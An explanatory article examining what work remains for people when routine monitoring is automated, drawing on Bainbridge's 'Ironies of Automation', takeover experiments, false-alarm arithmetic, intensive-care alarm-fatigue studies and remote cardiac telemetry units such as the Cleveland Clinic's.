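# Which human tasks remain once AI takes over routine monitoring

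## What automation leaves for people to do

On a general hospital ward, a nurse typically checks each patient's pulse, blood pressure, temperature, breathing rate and blood oxygen every four hours. The nurse records the numbers, most of which are normal, asks about pain, and notices that lunch is still on the tray. This is routine monitoring, which means observing something repeatedly, on a schedule or continuously, whether or not anything seems wrong. Pilots and control-room operators do it too, and engineers have spent decades automating it.

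If every patient on that ward wears a sensor that records pulse and breathing every minute, software can compare the readings with fixed limits and alert the nurse's phone when one falls outside them. The nurse's round then gets shorter or stops. The nurse still handles exceptions, which are cases the automatic process does not settle and passes to a person. The nurse also still does whatever nobody has found a way to automate, from washing a patient to explaining a diagnosis. These are the residual tasks, the work people still have after a machine takes over part of a job.

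Automated patient monitoring is meant to give nurses more time for the patients who need it. But it may also fill their day with difficult cases, and they may know less about each one than a nurse who had made rounds. This concern long predates AI, though AI has widened the range of monitoring that software can do.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, wrote the classic paper on what automation leaves for people to do, *Ironies of Automation*. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck, at a time when there was pressure to remove people from both. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, connects that pressure with the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. Investigators had found operator errors among the causes of the accident, and managers, designers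 and regulators responded by calling for systems without operators.

Bainbridge argues that designers who think of operators as unreliable automate every task they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", not chosen to suit people's abilities or to make a sensible job. In practice, the operator checks that the automatic system is working and, when it is not, steps in or calls someone more experienced.

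Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new output level with a few well-timed actions, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Someone who has long watched a computer make those moves may handle the plant like a novice. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, since people easily recall only what they often use. The operator also needs time to work out what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. A person who has to take over from a computer in a hurry doesn't have that time. People take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual, even though they have lost some through lack of practice.

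Bainbridge thought it nearly impossible for people to monitor automated systems well. Vigilance experiments had shown that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens. Engineers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. And if the computer makes the decisions because it makes them better than the operator, the operator has no good way to tell which ones are wrong.

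Bainbridge expected automation to erode both manual and thinking skills, but later evidence differs in part. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) summarises a study of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Their instrument scanning and hand-flying held up, but they navigated worse without the flight computer and were worse at recognising failures. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) treats aviation as the best-established template for deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, and calls the first field evidence from medicine contested. If the same pattern holds on hospital wards, it is not very reassuring, because a nurse answering an alarm relies mostly on judgement, the kind of skill that declined in the pilots.

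Bainbridge notes, however, that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice at thinking about the process. Loss of skill is therefore mainly a problem in very successful systems, which rarely need human intervention. Intensive care nurses, who answer alarms all day, face different problems.

### Three claims

The worry about residual tasks contains three claims, and any one of them can be true while the others are false:

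1. The cases that reach a person are harder, on average, than the cases that person used to handle.
2. The person knows less about each case.
3. The result is worse than it was when people did the whole job.

When automation takes over the easy cases, the average difficulty of the remaining ones may rise even though no single case has changed. Bainbridge made a stronger claim, that "taking away the easy parts" of a job can make the difficult parts harder than before. A nurse who took a patient's pulse at six, ten and two will probably find an alarm at four easier to interpret than a nurse who did not. This is a point about knowledge, so it belongs under the second claim.

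People who no longer do routine monitoring can lose two kinds of knowledge, context and situation awareness. Context is what a person knows about a case beyond the flagged signal, such as its history, its surroundings and what is normal for it. A pulse of 48 may be normal for a distance runner but worrying in a patient whose pulse was 80 this morning. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening in a process, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A colleague can explain much of the context in a minute, or the nurse can read it in the chart. Situation awareness is harder to pass on, which is presumably why Bainbridge's operators came in early.

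Whether automating monitoring makes results worse depends on the monitoring it replaced, and people tend to forget how patchy that was. A patient who starts to deteriorate ten minutes after a four-hourly round may wait nearly four hours for the next one. A badly informed nurse who arrives in five minutes could easily do more good than a well-informed nurse who arrives after three hours and fifty minutes. Results can also get worse even when the exceptions left to people are easy to handle. If the cause is repeatedly a loose sensor, people may stop hurrying to respond.

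### Taking over from a machine that fails

Researchers have tested the claim about knowledge mostly by letting people work alongside an automatic system and then breaking it. Endsley and Kiris did this in 1995 with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. They compared five arrangements, which Gawron describes:

- the person decided and acted alone;
- the system made suggestions, and the person decided and acted;
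- the system decided and acted, with the person's agreement;
- the system decided and acted unless the person vetoed it;
- the system did everything.

Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions when the expert system failed. Gawron reports that the share of correct responses was highest under manual control and lowest under full automation. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this loss was the change from active to passive processing, meaning that people take in less of a situation when they watch something else decide than when they have to decide themselves.

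Automation can also hide a fault while it is growing. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific that was gradually losing an engine, which the pilot did not notice because the autopilot compensated with the rudder. Then the autopilot failed as well, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it close to the water. This mechanism does not carry over neatly to a hospital ward, where a heart monitor may fail to sound an alarm but cannot hide a decline by correcting for it, because it does not treat the heart.

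Individual experiments on takeover are small, and their results conflict. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) revisit a 2014 meta-analysis in which they and others pooled 18 of these experiments. They were testing the lumberjack effect, named after the saying that taller trees fall harder, which predicts that more automation should help while it works and hurt more when it fails. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. Because few reported effect sizes, the team computed a rank correlation (which runs from −1 to +1) across the conditions within each experiment, then averaged across experiments. More automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked (+0.51 over 16 experiments), worse performance when people had to take the task back after a breakdown (−0.34 over nine),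 and lower situation awareness (−0.29 over eleven).

Both sides of the trade-off were steeper in experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. The correlation with takeover performance in that comparison was −0.90, but only two of the experiments had measured takeover, so this is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, it matters whether a monitoring system only supplies information or also chooses actions. A screen that displays everyone's readings only supplies information, while software that determines which patients nobody needs to look at is arguably choosing actions, since doing nothing is one of the options.

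The bigger weakness is that the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant, with different degrees of computer support. Situation awareness went up with more automation, and the expected penalty when something failed did not appear.

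Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a fair test. In the simulator, a plant valve failed while the computer support kept working. Each condition had only eight crews. To measure awareness, the experimenters asked operators which parameters were important, not what their current values were. The crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop with more automation. But Wickens and colleagues conceded that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings, and they left open how far the effect extends to such work.

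The disagreement about the valve is also relevant to a hospital ward. A patient can deteriorate while the sensor works properly, much as the valve failed while the computer worked, and the simulator study gives some reason to think that skilled staff cope well with this. The sensor can also miss the deterioration. The student experiments are closer to that case, but not very close. Their takeover results come from complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the task themselves, whereas a missed deterioration raises no alarm to prompt them to take over.

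In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley named the general problem the automation conundrum. The more reliable the automation is, the less aware the people overseeing it are, and the less likely they are to manage a takeover. So far, this claim seems well supported for novices in laboratories but unsettled for professionals at work.

### When the easy tasks go, and when the hard ones do

Machines can take over the hard parts of a job as well as the easy parts, though Bainbridge assumed they take the easy ones. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that automation raises the expertise an occupation demands when it removes tasks that require less expertise than the rest of the job, and lowers it when it removes tasks that require more. The same task can be the easy part of one occupation and the hard part of another, so one machine can raise the expertise needed in the first and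 lower it in the second.

Lecture slides from MIT (2026) give the example of an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks. Productivity rises whether those tasks are expert or inexpert. When the inexpert tasks go, average expertise and wages rise, and employment stays level or falls. When the expert tasks go, average expertise falls, employment rises, and wages stay level or fall. The data in *Expertise* fit this pattern. Wages rose and employment fell in occupations where automation had removed inexpert tasks, and the opposite happened where it had removed expert ones. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) says that removing inexpert tasks winnows out the less expert workers. On a ward, those might be the assistants who can take a blood pressure but cannot manage a crisis.

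On a four-hourly round, a nurse takes the patient's pulse and, while doing so, can notice that the patient is greyer and more muddled than yesterday. Taking a pulse is easy and a machine does it well, but noticing such a change is hard. Autor and Thompson's model treats an occupation as a bundle of tasks from which automation can remove some and leave others. The tasks in a round are harder to separate, because the nurse does both at once. A hospital that automates the pulse may therefore lose the noticing without intending to.

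Wages and employment are only indirect evidence of how hard a day's cases are, and they don't measure whether patients do better. Margondai and colleagues find a similar gap for current AI. Experiments suggest that the human contribution should move towards specifying, checking and overseeing, but that shift is barely visible in labour-market data so far.

### What a filter does to the queue

Arithmetic explains some of the work left for people. Suppose a hospital collects 100,000 observations, 100 of which show a real problem, and software filters them before anyone looks. The software flags 90% of the real problems (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 95% of the harmless observations (its specificity).

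| | Real problem | No problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, so a person looks | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Not flagged, so nobody looks | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

People now look at 5,085 cases where they used to look at 100,000. Of those, 90 are real, or 1.8%. That percentage is the positive predictive value, the share of alarms, alerts or flags that are true. It sounds dismal for a filter that is right at least nine times in ten on both kinds of observation. The reason is that real problems are rare: 5% of a very large number of harmless observations swamps 90% of a small number of real ones. In general,

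positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)),

where prevalence is the share of all observations that show a real problem, here 0.1%. Raising the sensitivity to a perfect 100% would only bring the value to about 2%. Raising the specificity from 95% to 99% would bring it to 8.3%.

The filter is still a big improvement for the person reviewing the flags, even though nearly all of them are false. About one flag in 57 (1.8%) is a real problem, compared with one observation in 1,000 before filtering, so real problems are almost 18 times as common among the flagged observations.

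It is unclear from these figures whether the 5,085 cases are harder. The 94,905 harmless observations that the filter removed were presumably easy, but many of the 4,995 false flags may be easy too, such as those caused by a slipped sensor or a patient who has just climbed the stairs. The ten real problems that the filter missed never reach a person, and they are likely to be the ones that look most like normal readings, which would make them some of the hardest cases.

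People also can't find those ten missed problems by working through the queue, however carefully they do it. If a second hospital had 200 real problems in its 100,000 observations and a filter that caught only 45% of them, its staff would see 90 real problems among 5,080 flagged cases. The two hospitals would look practically the same to their staff, although the first misses ten problems and the second misses 110. Staff can calculate the filter's positive predictive value from the flagged cases, but to estimate its sensitivity somebody has to check unflagged observations, which is slow work. In the first hospital, a random check of 1,000 unflagged observations would turn up a missed problem only about one time in ten.

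The filter can still be a good idea, depending on how nurses respond to its flags. Suppose that tired, hurried nurses who looked at all 100,000 observations would have caught 80 of the 100 problems, and the filter flags 90 of them. If the nurses act properly on all 90, ten more patients get help than before. If they act properly on only 80% of the 90, because most flags are false or because they no longer know the patients, they catch 72, eight fewer than without the filter.

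## Bedside alarms in intensive care

Machines took over much of the routine monitoring in intensive care units decades ago. A patient wears electrodes on the chest and a sensor on a finger, and a bedside monitor draws continuous traces, called waveforms, of the heartbeat, breathing and blood oxygen. Some patients also have a thin tube in an artery that measures blood pressure with every heartbeat. Nurses now have to answer the monitor's alarms instead of counting pulses.

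### How a waveform becomes an alarm

The monitor's software detects each beat in the electrocardiogram (ECG), the trace of the heart's electrical activity, then calculates the heart rate and compares it with an upper and a lower limit. Breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen have limits too. Each unit has default settings, which apply to every new patient until someone changes them. Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018), in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, describe a unit whose default limits were 50 and 120 heartbeats a minute, 8 and 30 breaths a minute, and a minimum blood oxygen of 88%. An alarm may also have a delay. On that unit, the low-oxygen alarm made no sound for the first 15 seconds.

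Monitors also raise arrhythmia alarms, when the software recognises an abnormal heart rhythm, and technical alarms, when the signal is noisy or a sensor has come loose. The most urgent alarms keep beeping until someone silences them, while the least urgent only put a line of text on the screen.

The nurse then has to find the source, look at the patient and the trace, and judge whether anything is wrong. If so, the nurse treats the problem or calls a doctor; otherwise, the nurse silences the alarm and may fix a sensor or change a limit. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* counted a response as effective only if the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted it and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. Nurses did this for 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual on alarm management and 46.9% afterwards. This standard is strict, since an experienced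 nurse may recognise a false alarm at a glance.

### A month of alarms in San Francisco

Drew and colleagues (2014), a team of nurses and engineers at the University of California, San Francisco, recorded every alarm in the medical centre's five adult intensive care units throughout March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients, who set off 2,558,760 alarms: 1,154,201 for arrhythmias, 612,927 for readings outside their limits and 791,632 for technical problems. Most of these were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 audible alarms per bed per day. At that rate, a nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

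A third of all the alarms, nearly all of them silent, were for premature ventricular contractions, early beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Doctors once treated these beats with drugs, and nurses relied on the alarms to know when to start. In 1989 a large trial found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. Doctors changed their treatment, but the monitors kept reporting the beats.

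Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 arrhythmia alarms of six types that the hospital considered important enough to make a sound. They compared the ECG with the patient's other waveforms and records. For example, if the monitor reported a stopped heart while the blood pressure waveform still showed a pulse, the alarm was false. The nurses judged 88.8% of the alarms false.

| Alarm | What sets it off | Alarms | False |
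|---|---|---|---|
| Asystole | No heartbeat for about 5 to 6 seconds | 792 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular fibrillation | A coarse, fluttering trace with no distinct beats | 158 | 32.3% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | At least 6 ventricular beats in a row, at 100 a minute or more | 3,861 | 86.8% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | At least 6 ventricular beats, at 50 to 100 a minute | 4,361 | 94.8% |
| Pause | No heartbeat for 3 seconds | 2,239 | 87.7% |
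| Ventricular bradycardia | At least 3 ventricular beats in a row, at 50 a minute or less | 1,260 | 96.7% |
| All six | | 12,671 | 88.8% |

The 88.8% applies only to the 12,671 arrhythmia alarms the team checked, about 1% of the 1.15 million total, which they picked by type, not at random. People often quote it as if it applied to all 1.15 million. AHRQ PSNet's *Insights into the problem of alarm fatigue with physiologic monitor devices* (2016), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, goes further and says that the vast majority of alarms were false positives. A single patient produced 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms, so another month might have given a noticeably different percentage.

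Even a true alarm may need no response. The team found 502 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can kill. One patient accounted for 334 of them, and that patient's implanted device stopped each episode automatically. Of the other 168, only 12, all life-threatening, lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment. Counting false alarms, roughly one ventricular tachycardia alarm in 300 was for an episode that long, and the nurse could not tell which one without looking.

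The monitors seem to have caught the emergencies. Seventeen patients had a cardiac or respiratory arrest during the month, and several alarms preceded each one. The team could not count less dramatic problems that the monitors missed. On the available data, though, the monitors had high sensitivity and a very low positive predictive value, as one would expect when emergencies are rare.

Only about 9% of the false alarms came with a poor signal, such as from a loose electrode. The software caused much of the problem. The monitors derived seven views of the heart, called leads, from five electrodes. Some patients' heartbeats looked small in several leads, so the software missed them and reported a pause or a stopped heart (asystole). In 91% of the false asystole alarms, a beat was visible in at least one lead. Pacemakers and some heart conditions also change the shape of a beat, which led the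 software to mistake ordinary rhythms for ventricular ones. The monitors had a special mode for pacemakers, but staff had switched it on for only a third of the patients who needed it. Movement also caused false alarms. Brushing teeth, for example, can look like ventricular tachycardia.

Other alarms came from settings that did not suit the patient. One patient had persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, and an average heart rate of 130 to 135. Nobody raised the alarm's upper limit of 130, so the patient set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

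GE Healthcare, which made the monitors, paid for the study. This may matter less than it sounds, because many of the team's recommendations are criticisms of how monitors work.

### Do nurses respond more slowly?

Alarm fatigue is a slower or weaker response to alarms after exposure to many that needed no action. People readily show it in psychology experiments, but evidence from hospitals was scarce until Bonafide and colleagues (2015) published *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*. They filmed 36 nurses and 40 children in patients' rooms at a children's hospital for 210 hours, with half the sessions in intensive care and half on a general ward. They timed how long the nurse took to enter the room or look in through a door or window after each potentially critical alarm that sounded with no clinician present. They also counted the child's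 non-actionable alarms over the previous two hours, meaning alarms that were either false or accurate but unimportant.

In intensive care, the modelled response time was 2.8 minutes after fewer than 30 non-actionable alarms, 5.3 minutes after 30 to 79, and 8.5 minutes after 80 or more. On the ward, the modelled times for the same alarm ranges were 7.7, 11.5 and 15.6 minutes.

This is consistent with alarm fatigue but doesn't establish it. The highest intensive care group contained only 27 alarms, and the sample was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the children were. A nurse whose patient sets off 80 alarms in two hours may well be busy. Responding slowly can also be sensible, since only 12.9% of alarms for clinical conditions in intensive care and 1.0% on the ward were actionable. A nurse who has seen a child repeatedly kick off a sensor has some reason to finish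 giving another child a drug before checking the next alarm.

A larger video study at a children's hospital suggests that nurses choose which alarms to answer quickly. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that 38 nurses cared for 100 children over 551 hours of video, and that only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable. Nurses typically took 10.4 minutes to respond, but 1.2 minutes for lethal arrhythmias. They were still listening, although ten minutes is a long time if one of the other alarms turns out to be real.

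### Deaths and the rules that followed

In 2010 the US press reported that a patient had died at a prestigious hospital. The patient's monitor had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

Three years later the Joint Commission (2013), which accredits US hospitals, issued a national warning about alarms. ECRI (2013), a non-profit that studies the safety of medical technology, gives the figures behind the warning. Between January 2009 and June 2012 the commission received reports of 98 alarm-related events, of which 80 ended in death and 13 in permanent loss of function. A separate Food and Drug Administration database listed more than 560 alarm-related deaths over four years. Hospitals under-report such events, so the true numbers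 are probably higher. But the figures include every kind of alarm-related problem, so they can't be used to work out how many patients died because staff had grown used to the noise.

The Joint Commission made alarm safety a national goal for hospitals in 2014. The current version, in *National Performance Goals* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It sets no maximum number of alarms, but it requires each hospital to identify its most important ones, considering the harm if staff miss an alarm and whether the alarm merely adds noise. Hospitals must also have written policies on suitable alarm settings, when staff may turn an alarm off, and who may change its limits.

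At the hospital where Bonafide and colleagues filmed, the nurse was the person most likely to know that an alarm limit was wrong for a particular child, but needed a doctor's order to change it.

### Fewer alarms

A hospital can change its default alarm settings without knowing anything about individual patients. After their study, the San Francisco units silenced the alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm, because guidelines don't recommend treating it. The team expected this to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month, only about 1% of the total. A transplant and cardiac unit went further by switching off alarms for several minor rhythms, delaying the oxygen alarm by ten seconds, turning down the volume of less urgent alarms and training its staff. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* reports that alarm fatigue there did not improve enough.

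Delays seem more effective, at least in simulations. Many low readings correct themselves within seconds, so a monitor that waits before sounding avoids those alarms. *An investigation of sound levels on intensive care units* cites a 2009 estimate by Görges and colleagues that a 19-second delay would eliminate 67% of the intensive care alarms that staff ignored or that achieved nothing. *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization* replayed recordings from 3,430 general-ward patients under different settings. With an oxygen saturation limit of 85%, lengthening the delay from 20 to 40 seconds cut the expected alarms from 4.8 to 2.7 per patient per day. Lowering the limit from 89% to 85% had a larger effect, cutting the expected alarms from 22.8 to 3.7 with a 30-second delay.

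However, a patient whose oxygen really is falling also has to wait. *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit* does not assess that risk, but concludes that it depends on the patient.

Someone who knows the patient can set limits more precisely. Raising the upper heart-rate limit to 150 would have prevented thousands of alarms for the San Francisco patient with atrial fibrillation. But that is safe only if somebody knows that the fast rhythm is an old problem that doctors are already managing. Nurses often keep the default limits. In *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units*, staff had changed the heart-rate limits for 172 patients but not for another 165.

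Ruppel and colleagues tested software that prompts nurses to adjust alarm settings. The prompt appeared if somebody silenced the same alarm five times in half an hour, or if the reading spent more than 20% of that time outside its limit. Over two months, the alarms that the software covered fell by 4.7% compared with the two months before installation. Heart-rate alarms fell by 9.3%, breathing alarms by 11.8% and arterial-pressure alarms by 15.9%, but oxygen alarms hardly changed. The study had no comparison unit, and two of the researchers worked for the company that makes the software.

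Other attempts have had very different results. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviewed nine recent studies. On a children's unit, adjusting heart-rate and breathing limits by about 15% cut non-actionable alarms by 43%. In another study, alarms became more frequent after staff fitted the settings to each patient. That isn't necessarily a failure, since some patients need tighter limits. The studies rarely measured what happened to patients, so it is unclear whether fewer alarms mean fewer deaths.

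Software may take over some of the work of fitting alarm limits to each patient. *Alarm Management in Intensive Care* describes a project that uses AI to suggest these limits from monitoring data, alarm logs and medical records. This would help only where the records contain what the nurse knows. Better rhythm detection doesn't depend on that knowledge, and the San Francisco team thought software using all seven ECG leads could avoid many of the false alarms.

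### Watching the monitor as well as the patient

Alarm counts don't capture all the ways alarms affect a nurse's work. For *Digital Gaze and Vicarious Trauma Among Intensive Care Unit Nurses*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 nurses at a hospital in Hangzhou, China. The nurses kept watching the screen, often while washing or treating the patient, because they were afraid of missing a change, although alarms should in principle make this unnecessary. Alarms also kept interrupting them. One nurse described starting a procedure, stopping for an alarm, writing two lines of notes and then dealing with a pump.

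Some nurses also feared that doctors standing beside them and looking at the same screen would take an unstable reading as a sign of poor nursing, even when the nurses had little control over the treatment. A senior nurse said that "responsibility is huge, but power is limited". Some still heard alarms at home. The nurses asked for clearer levels of urgency, displays that show trends, and a period after a resuscitation when minor alarms would not sound. The interviews come from a single unit, and nurses with strong feelings about alarms may have been more likely to take part, so the interviews don't show how common these experiences are.

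None of these nurses complained of knowing too little about their patients. Intensive care nurses usually have only one or two patients and spend much of the shift at the bedside. In the intensive care sessions that Bonafide and colleagues filmed, a clinician was already in the room for about two-thirds of the potentially critical alarms. Automation gave these nurses many alarms to sort through but left them beside the patient, where a look is often enough to judge an alarm. Intensive care is therefore a good place to study how alarms affect workload, but a poor one for studying what happens when people lose context. The general ward in the same study is more useful for studying loss of context, because a clinician was in the room for only about a quarter of such alarms and the message on the nurse's phone gave only the room number and the word "monitor".

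## Heart monitoring from a remote room

Many hospital patients outside intensive care wear a small transmitter wired to electrodes on the chest. It sends the heart's trace to a bank of screens, an arrangement called telemetry. The patient's nurse has several other patients and can't watch the screens all the time, so some hospitals employ technicians, or "monitor watchers", to do this and phone the nurse when something looks wrong. Sandau and Funk (2019), in *What Happened on Telemetry?*, cite a US survey in which 61% of respondents said their hospital used monitor watchers. Of those, 62% said the watchers sat somewhere other than the ward, so the person sorting the alarms may never have met the patient.

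### One technician, 48 patients

The Cleveland Clinic, an Ohio-based hospital group, runs its central monitoring unit from an office several miles from the hospital, according to *How hospitals are using control centers to predict patient emergencies* in Becker's Hospital Review. In 2014 each technician there watched up to 48 patients, spread across the main campus and three regional hospitals. Daniel Cantillon, the cardiologist who directed the unit, wanted to keep technicians away from the noise and interruptions of a ward. Senior technicians supervised them, and in the trade magazine Practical Patient Care, Cantillon compares this to the way casinos watch their card dealers.

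DeWaay and Steinberg, two doctors who reviewed the unit's results, describe the procedure. A doctor orders telemetry and gives a reason. The nurse attaches the electrodes and notifies the unit, and a technician there starts watching the heart rhythm. If the rhythm changes, the technician phones the nurse. If the patient seems to be declining fast, the technician also calls the emergency response team, which consists of a doctor, a nurse and a respiratory therapist. Every shift, the ward has to tell the unit which nurses are on duty.

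| Step | What the technician knows | What the nurse knows |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse connects the patient | The reason for monitoring and the normal trace | How the patient looks and feels, and the plan for the day |
| The rhythm changes | The new rhythm, and whether the signal looks noisy | Often nothing yet |
| The technician phones | Whom to call, but not whether that nurse is free | The rhythm, as the technician describes it |
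| The nurse reaches the patient | Only the trace, until somebody reports back | Whether the patient is awake, breathing and has a pulse |

The procedure assumes that the nurse knows where the patient is. In a case first reported by STAT News and retold in Advisory Board's *Cleveland Clinic wants to detect cardiac events an hour before they happen*, the patient had left the ward for the imaging department. Technicians saw the start of ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can kill, and called his nurses. Kris Rhode, who took the call, said staff saw from his trace how serious it was, worked out where he was and reached him within two minutes. According to Becker's Hospital Review, his heart never stopped.

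A heart trace looks the same whether the patient is in bed or in a scanner. Cantillon told Practical Patient Care that technicians "may barely notice" where a patient is. He saw this as an advantage because one room could cover hospitals in Ohio and Florida, but it is one only if someone at the hospital can find the patient when a technician calls.

### The first 13 months

Cantillon and colleagues published the unit's results in the medical journal JAMA in 2016. Between March 2014 and April 2015, doctors ordered telemetry for 99,048 patients, and the technicians sent 410,534 notifications to 61 nursing units, or about 17 a day to each. 2 Minute Medicine, which summarises medical papers, reports that 52% of the notifications had nothing to do with heart rhythm or blood flow, and that 80% of those, or about 42% of all notifications, were about lead failure, such as a loose electrode. Much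 of the work the remote room sent to nurses was therefore easy, though it still interrupted them.

The best-known result is the unit's 79% detection rate, but accounts differ on what that figure covers. The emergency team attended monitored patients 3,243 times. In 979 of those cases (30%), the patient's heart rate or rhythm had changed during the previous hour. The technicians spotted the change and told staff in 772 of the 979 cases (79%), which is 24% of all 3,243 emergencies. Medical Xpress' *Study examines use of off-site monitoring of cardiac telemetry and clinical outcomes* (2016) wrongly says the unit gave notice before most emergency calls.

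In the other 2,264 emergencies, the heart gave no such warning. Cantillon, Burkle and colleagues (2019), in *Indication‐specific event rates among hospitalized patients undergoing continuous cardiac monitoring*, examined the calls from the main campus and classed only about half as cardiac. The rest included bleeding, sepsis and confusion. A nurse who talked to the patient an hour ago has a good chance of noticing new confusion, which a technician is unlikely to detect from a heart trace.

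Healio's *Off-site central monitoring applying standardized cardiac telemetry safe, effective* (2016) breaks down the 207 changes that the unit did not report in time. Technicians missed 176, 16 coincided with the emergency call, and procedures failed in 15. The study had no comparison group for detection, so it does not show whether nurses on the wards would have missed more. Workload may have contributed to the misses. Sandau and Funk cite a simulation trial in which watchers were significantly slower to recognise serious rhythms when they had more than 40 patients.

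On the main campus, technicians called the emergency team directly 105 times. Twenty-seven of those patients had a cardiac or respiratory arrest, and staff restored circulation in 25 of them, or 93%. Cleveland Clinic's *Centralized Cardiac Telemetry Monitoring Slashes Alarm Fatigue, Saves Lives* compares this with a national survival rate of about 24%. The comparison makes the unit look better than it should, because patients can die after their circulation is restored, and because a technician had seen all of these arrests coming or caught them at once. Across the hospitals, the total number of arrests, counting patients with and without monitors, barely changed, from 126 in the 13 months before the study period to 122 during it.

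### Stricter rules on whom to monitor

In 2014 the Cleveland Clinic also tightened its rules for ordering telemetry. Doctors had to choose from 23 reasons, based largely on American Heart Association guidelines, and renew the order after 72 hours. The average number of monitored patients fell from 670 to 580. The study lists this as a 15.5% reduction, which is the drop of 90 divided by the later figure. As a share of the original 670, the reduction is 13.4%.

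The rules almost certainly caused this fall, since technicians don't decide who gets a monitor, and Cantillon himself credits them. Other hospitals have had similar results by changing how monitoring is ordered. *Aligning cardiac monitoring with American Heart Association Guidelines* covers a ten-hospital group that built the guidelines into its electronic order form, and compares 117,814 hospital stays before the change with 49,006 after it. Telemetry use fell significantly, with no significant change in outcomes, including deaths and length of stay.

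The effect of remote monitoring is much harder to determine. The Cleveland Clinic describes the study period as the unit's first 13 months. If so, the before-and-after comparison mixes the effects of the new unit and the new rules. DeWaay and Steinberg write that the unit was already monitoring patients before the new rules, in which case the comparison mainly tests the rules. Either way, the steady number of arrests suggests that the hospitals could monitor fewer people without obvious harm, but it doesn't indicate whether monitoring from a remote room is safer or more dangerous than monitoring on a ward.

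The rules may also have made the technicians' job easier, since leaving out low-risk patients should raise the share of alarms that signal a real problem. But the reason for monitoring is only a rough guide to risk. Cantillon and colleagues found that emergency calls followed 6.9% of monitoring orders for blood clots in the legs or lungs and 1.3% of orders after heart surgery. Heart surgery patients often stay on specialised wards, where staff can handle problems that another ward would treat as an emergency, so their lower rate doesn't show that they are healthier. Doctors also typed in their own reason for 14% of orders.

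### Dismissing alarms before a nurse hears them

Monitor watchers can also stop alarms from reaching the nurse, which should reduce alarm fatigue. Palchaudhuri, Chen and colleagues studied this at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore (*Telemetry Monitor Watchers Reduce Bedside Nurses' Exposure to Alarms*, 2017). Two medical assistants with extra training watched up to 96 transmitters from a station inside the hospital. They had 15 seconds to dismiss an alarm for a possibly lethal rhythm, 30 seconds for a very fast or slow heartbeat, and 60 seconds for a loose lead or low battery. If they didn't dismiss the alarm in time, the system texted the patient's nurse, then the nurse in charge of the ward if nobody responded.

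Over two months in 2014, the system raised 20,775 alarms and the watchers dismissed 18,051 of them, or 87%. They dismissed 74% of the 6,954 alarms for possibly lethal rhythms. The remaining 1,784 went to nurses, and none led to a call for the resuscitation team.

Alarms for possibly lethal rhythms made up about a third of all alarms before screening but 65% of those that reached nurses. Probably none of these was for a true lethal rhythm, although a nurse might reasonably conclude that the watchers had passed on the serious cases. The 15-second limit may explain part of the increase, because an alarm also went to the nurse when the watchers ran out of time.

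The study provides much less evidence on whether the watchers dismissed alarms they should not have. The researchers treated a dismissal as a sign that the alarm needed no action, and did not check each dismissed alarm. They reviewed every resuscitation call, but there were only seven, and only two of those patients were on telemetry. Both had low oxygen, not a lethal rhythm. The watchers therefore probably did not dismiss many fatal alarms, but they could have dismissed a dangerous one that did not lead to an arrest. Ruppel and Funk (2017), in *Monitor watchers and alarm fatigue*, recommend that a future study review the dismissed alarms themselves.

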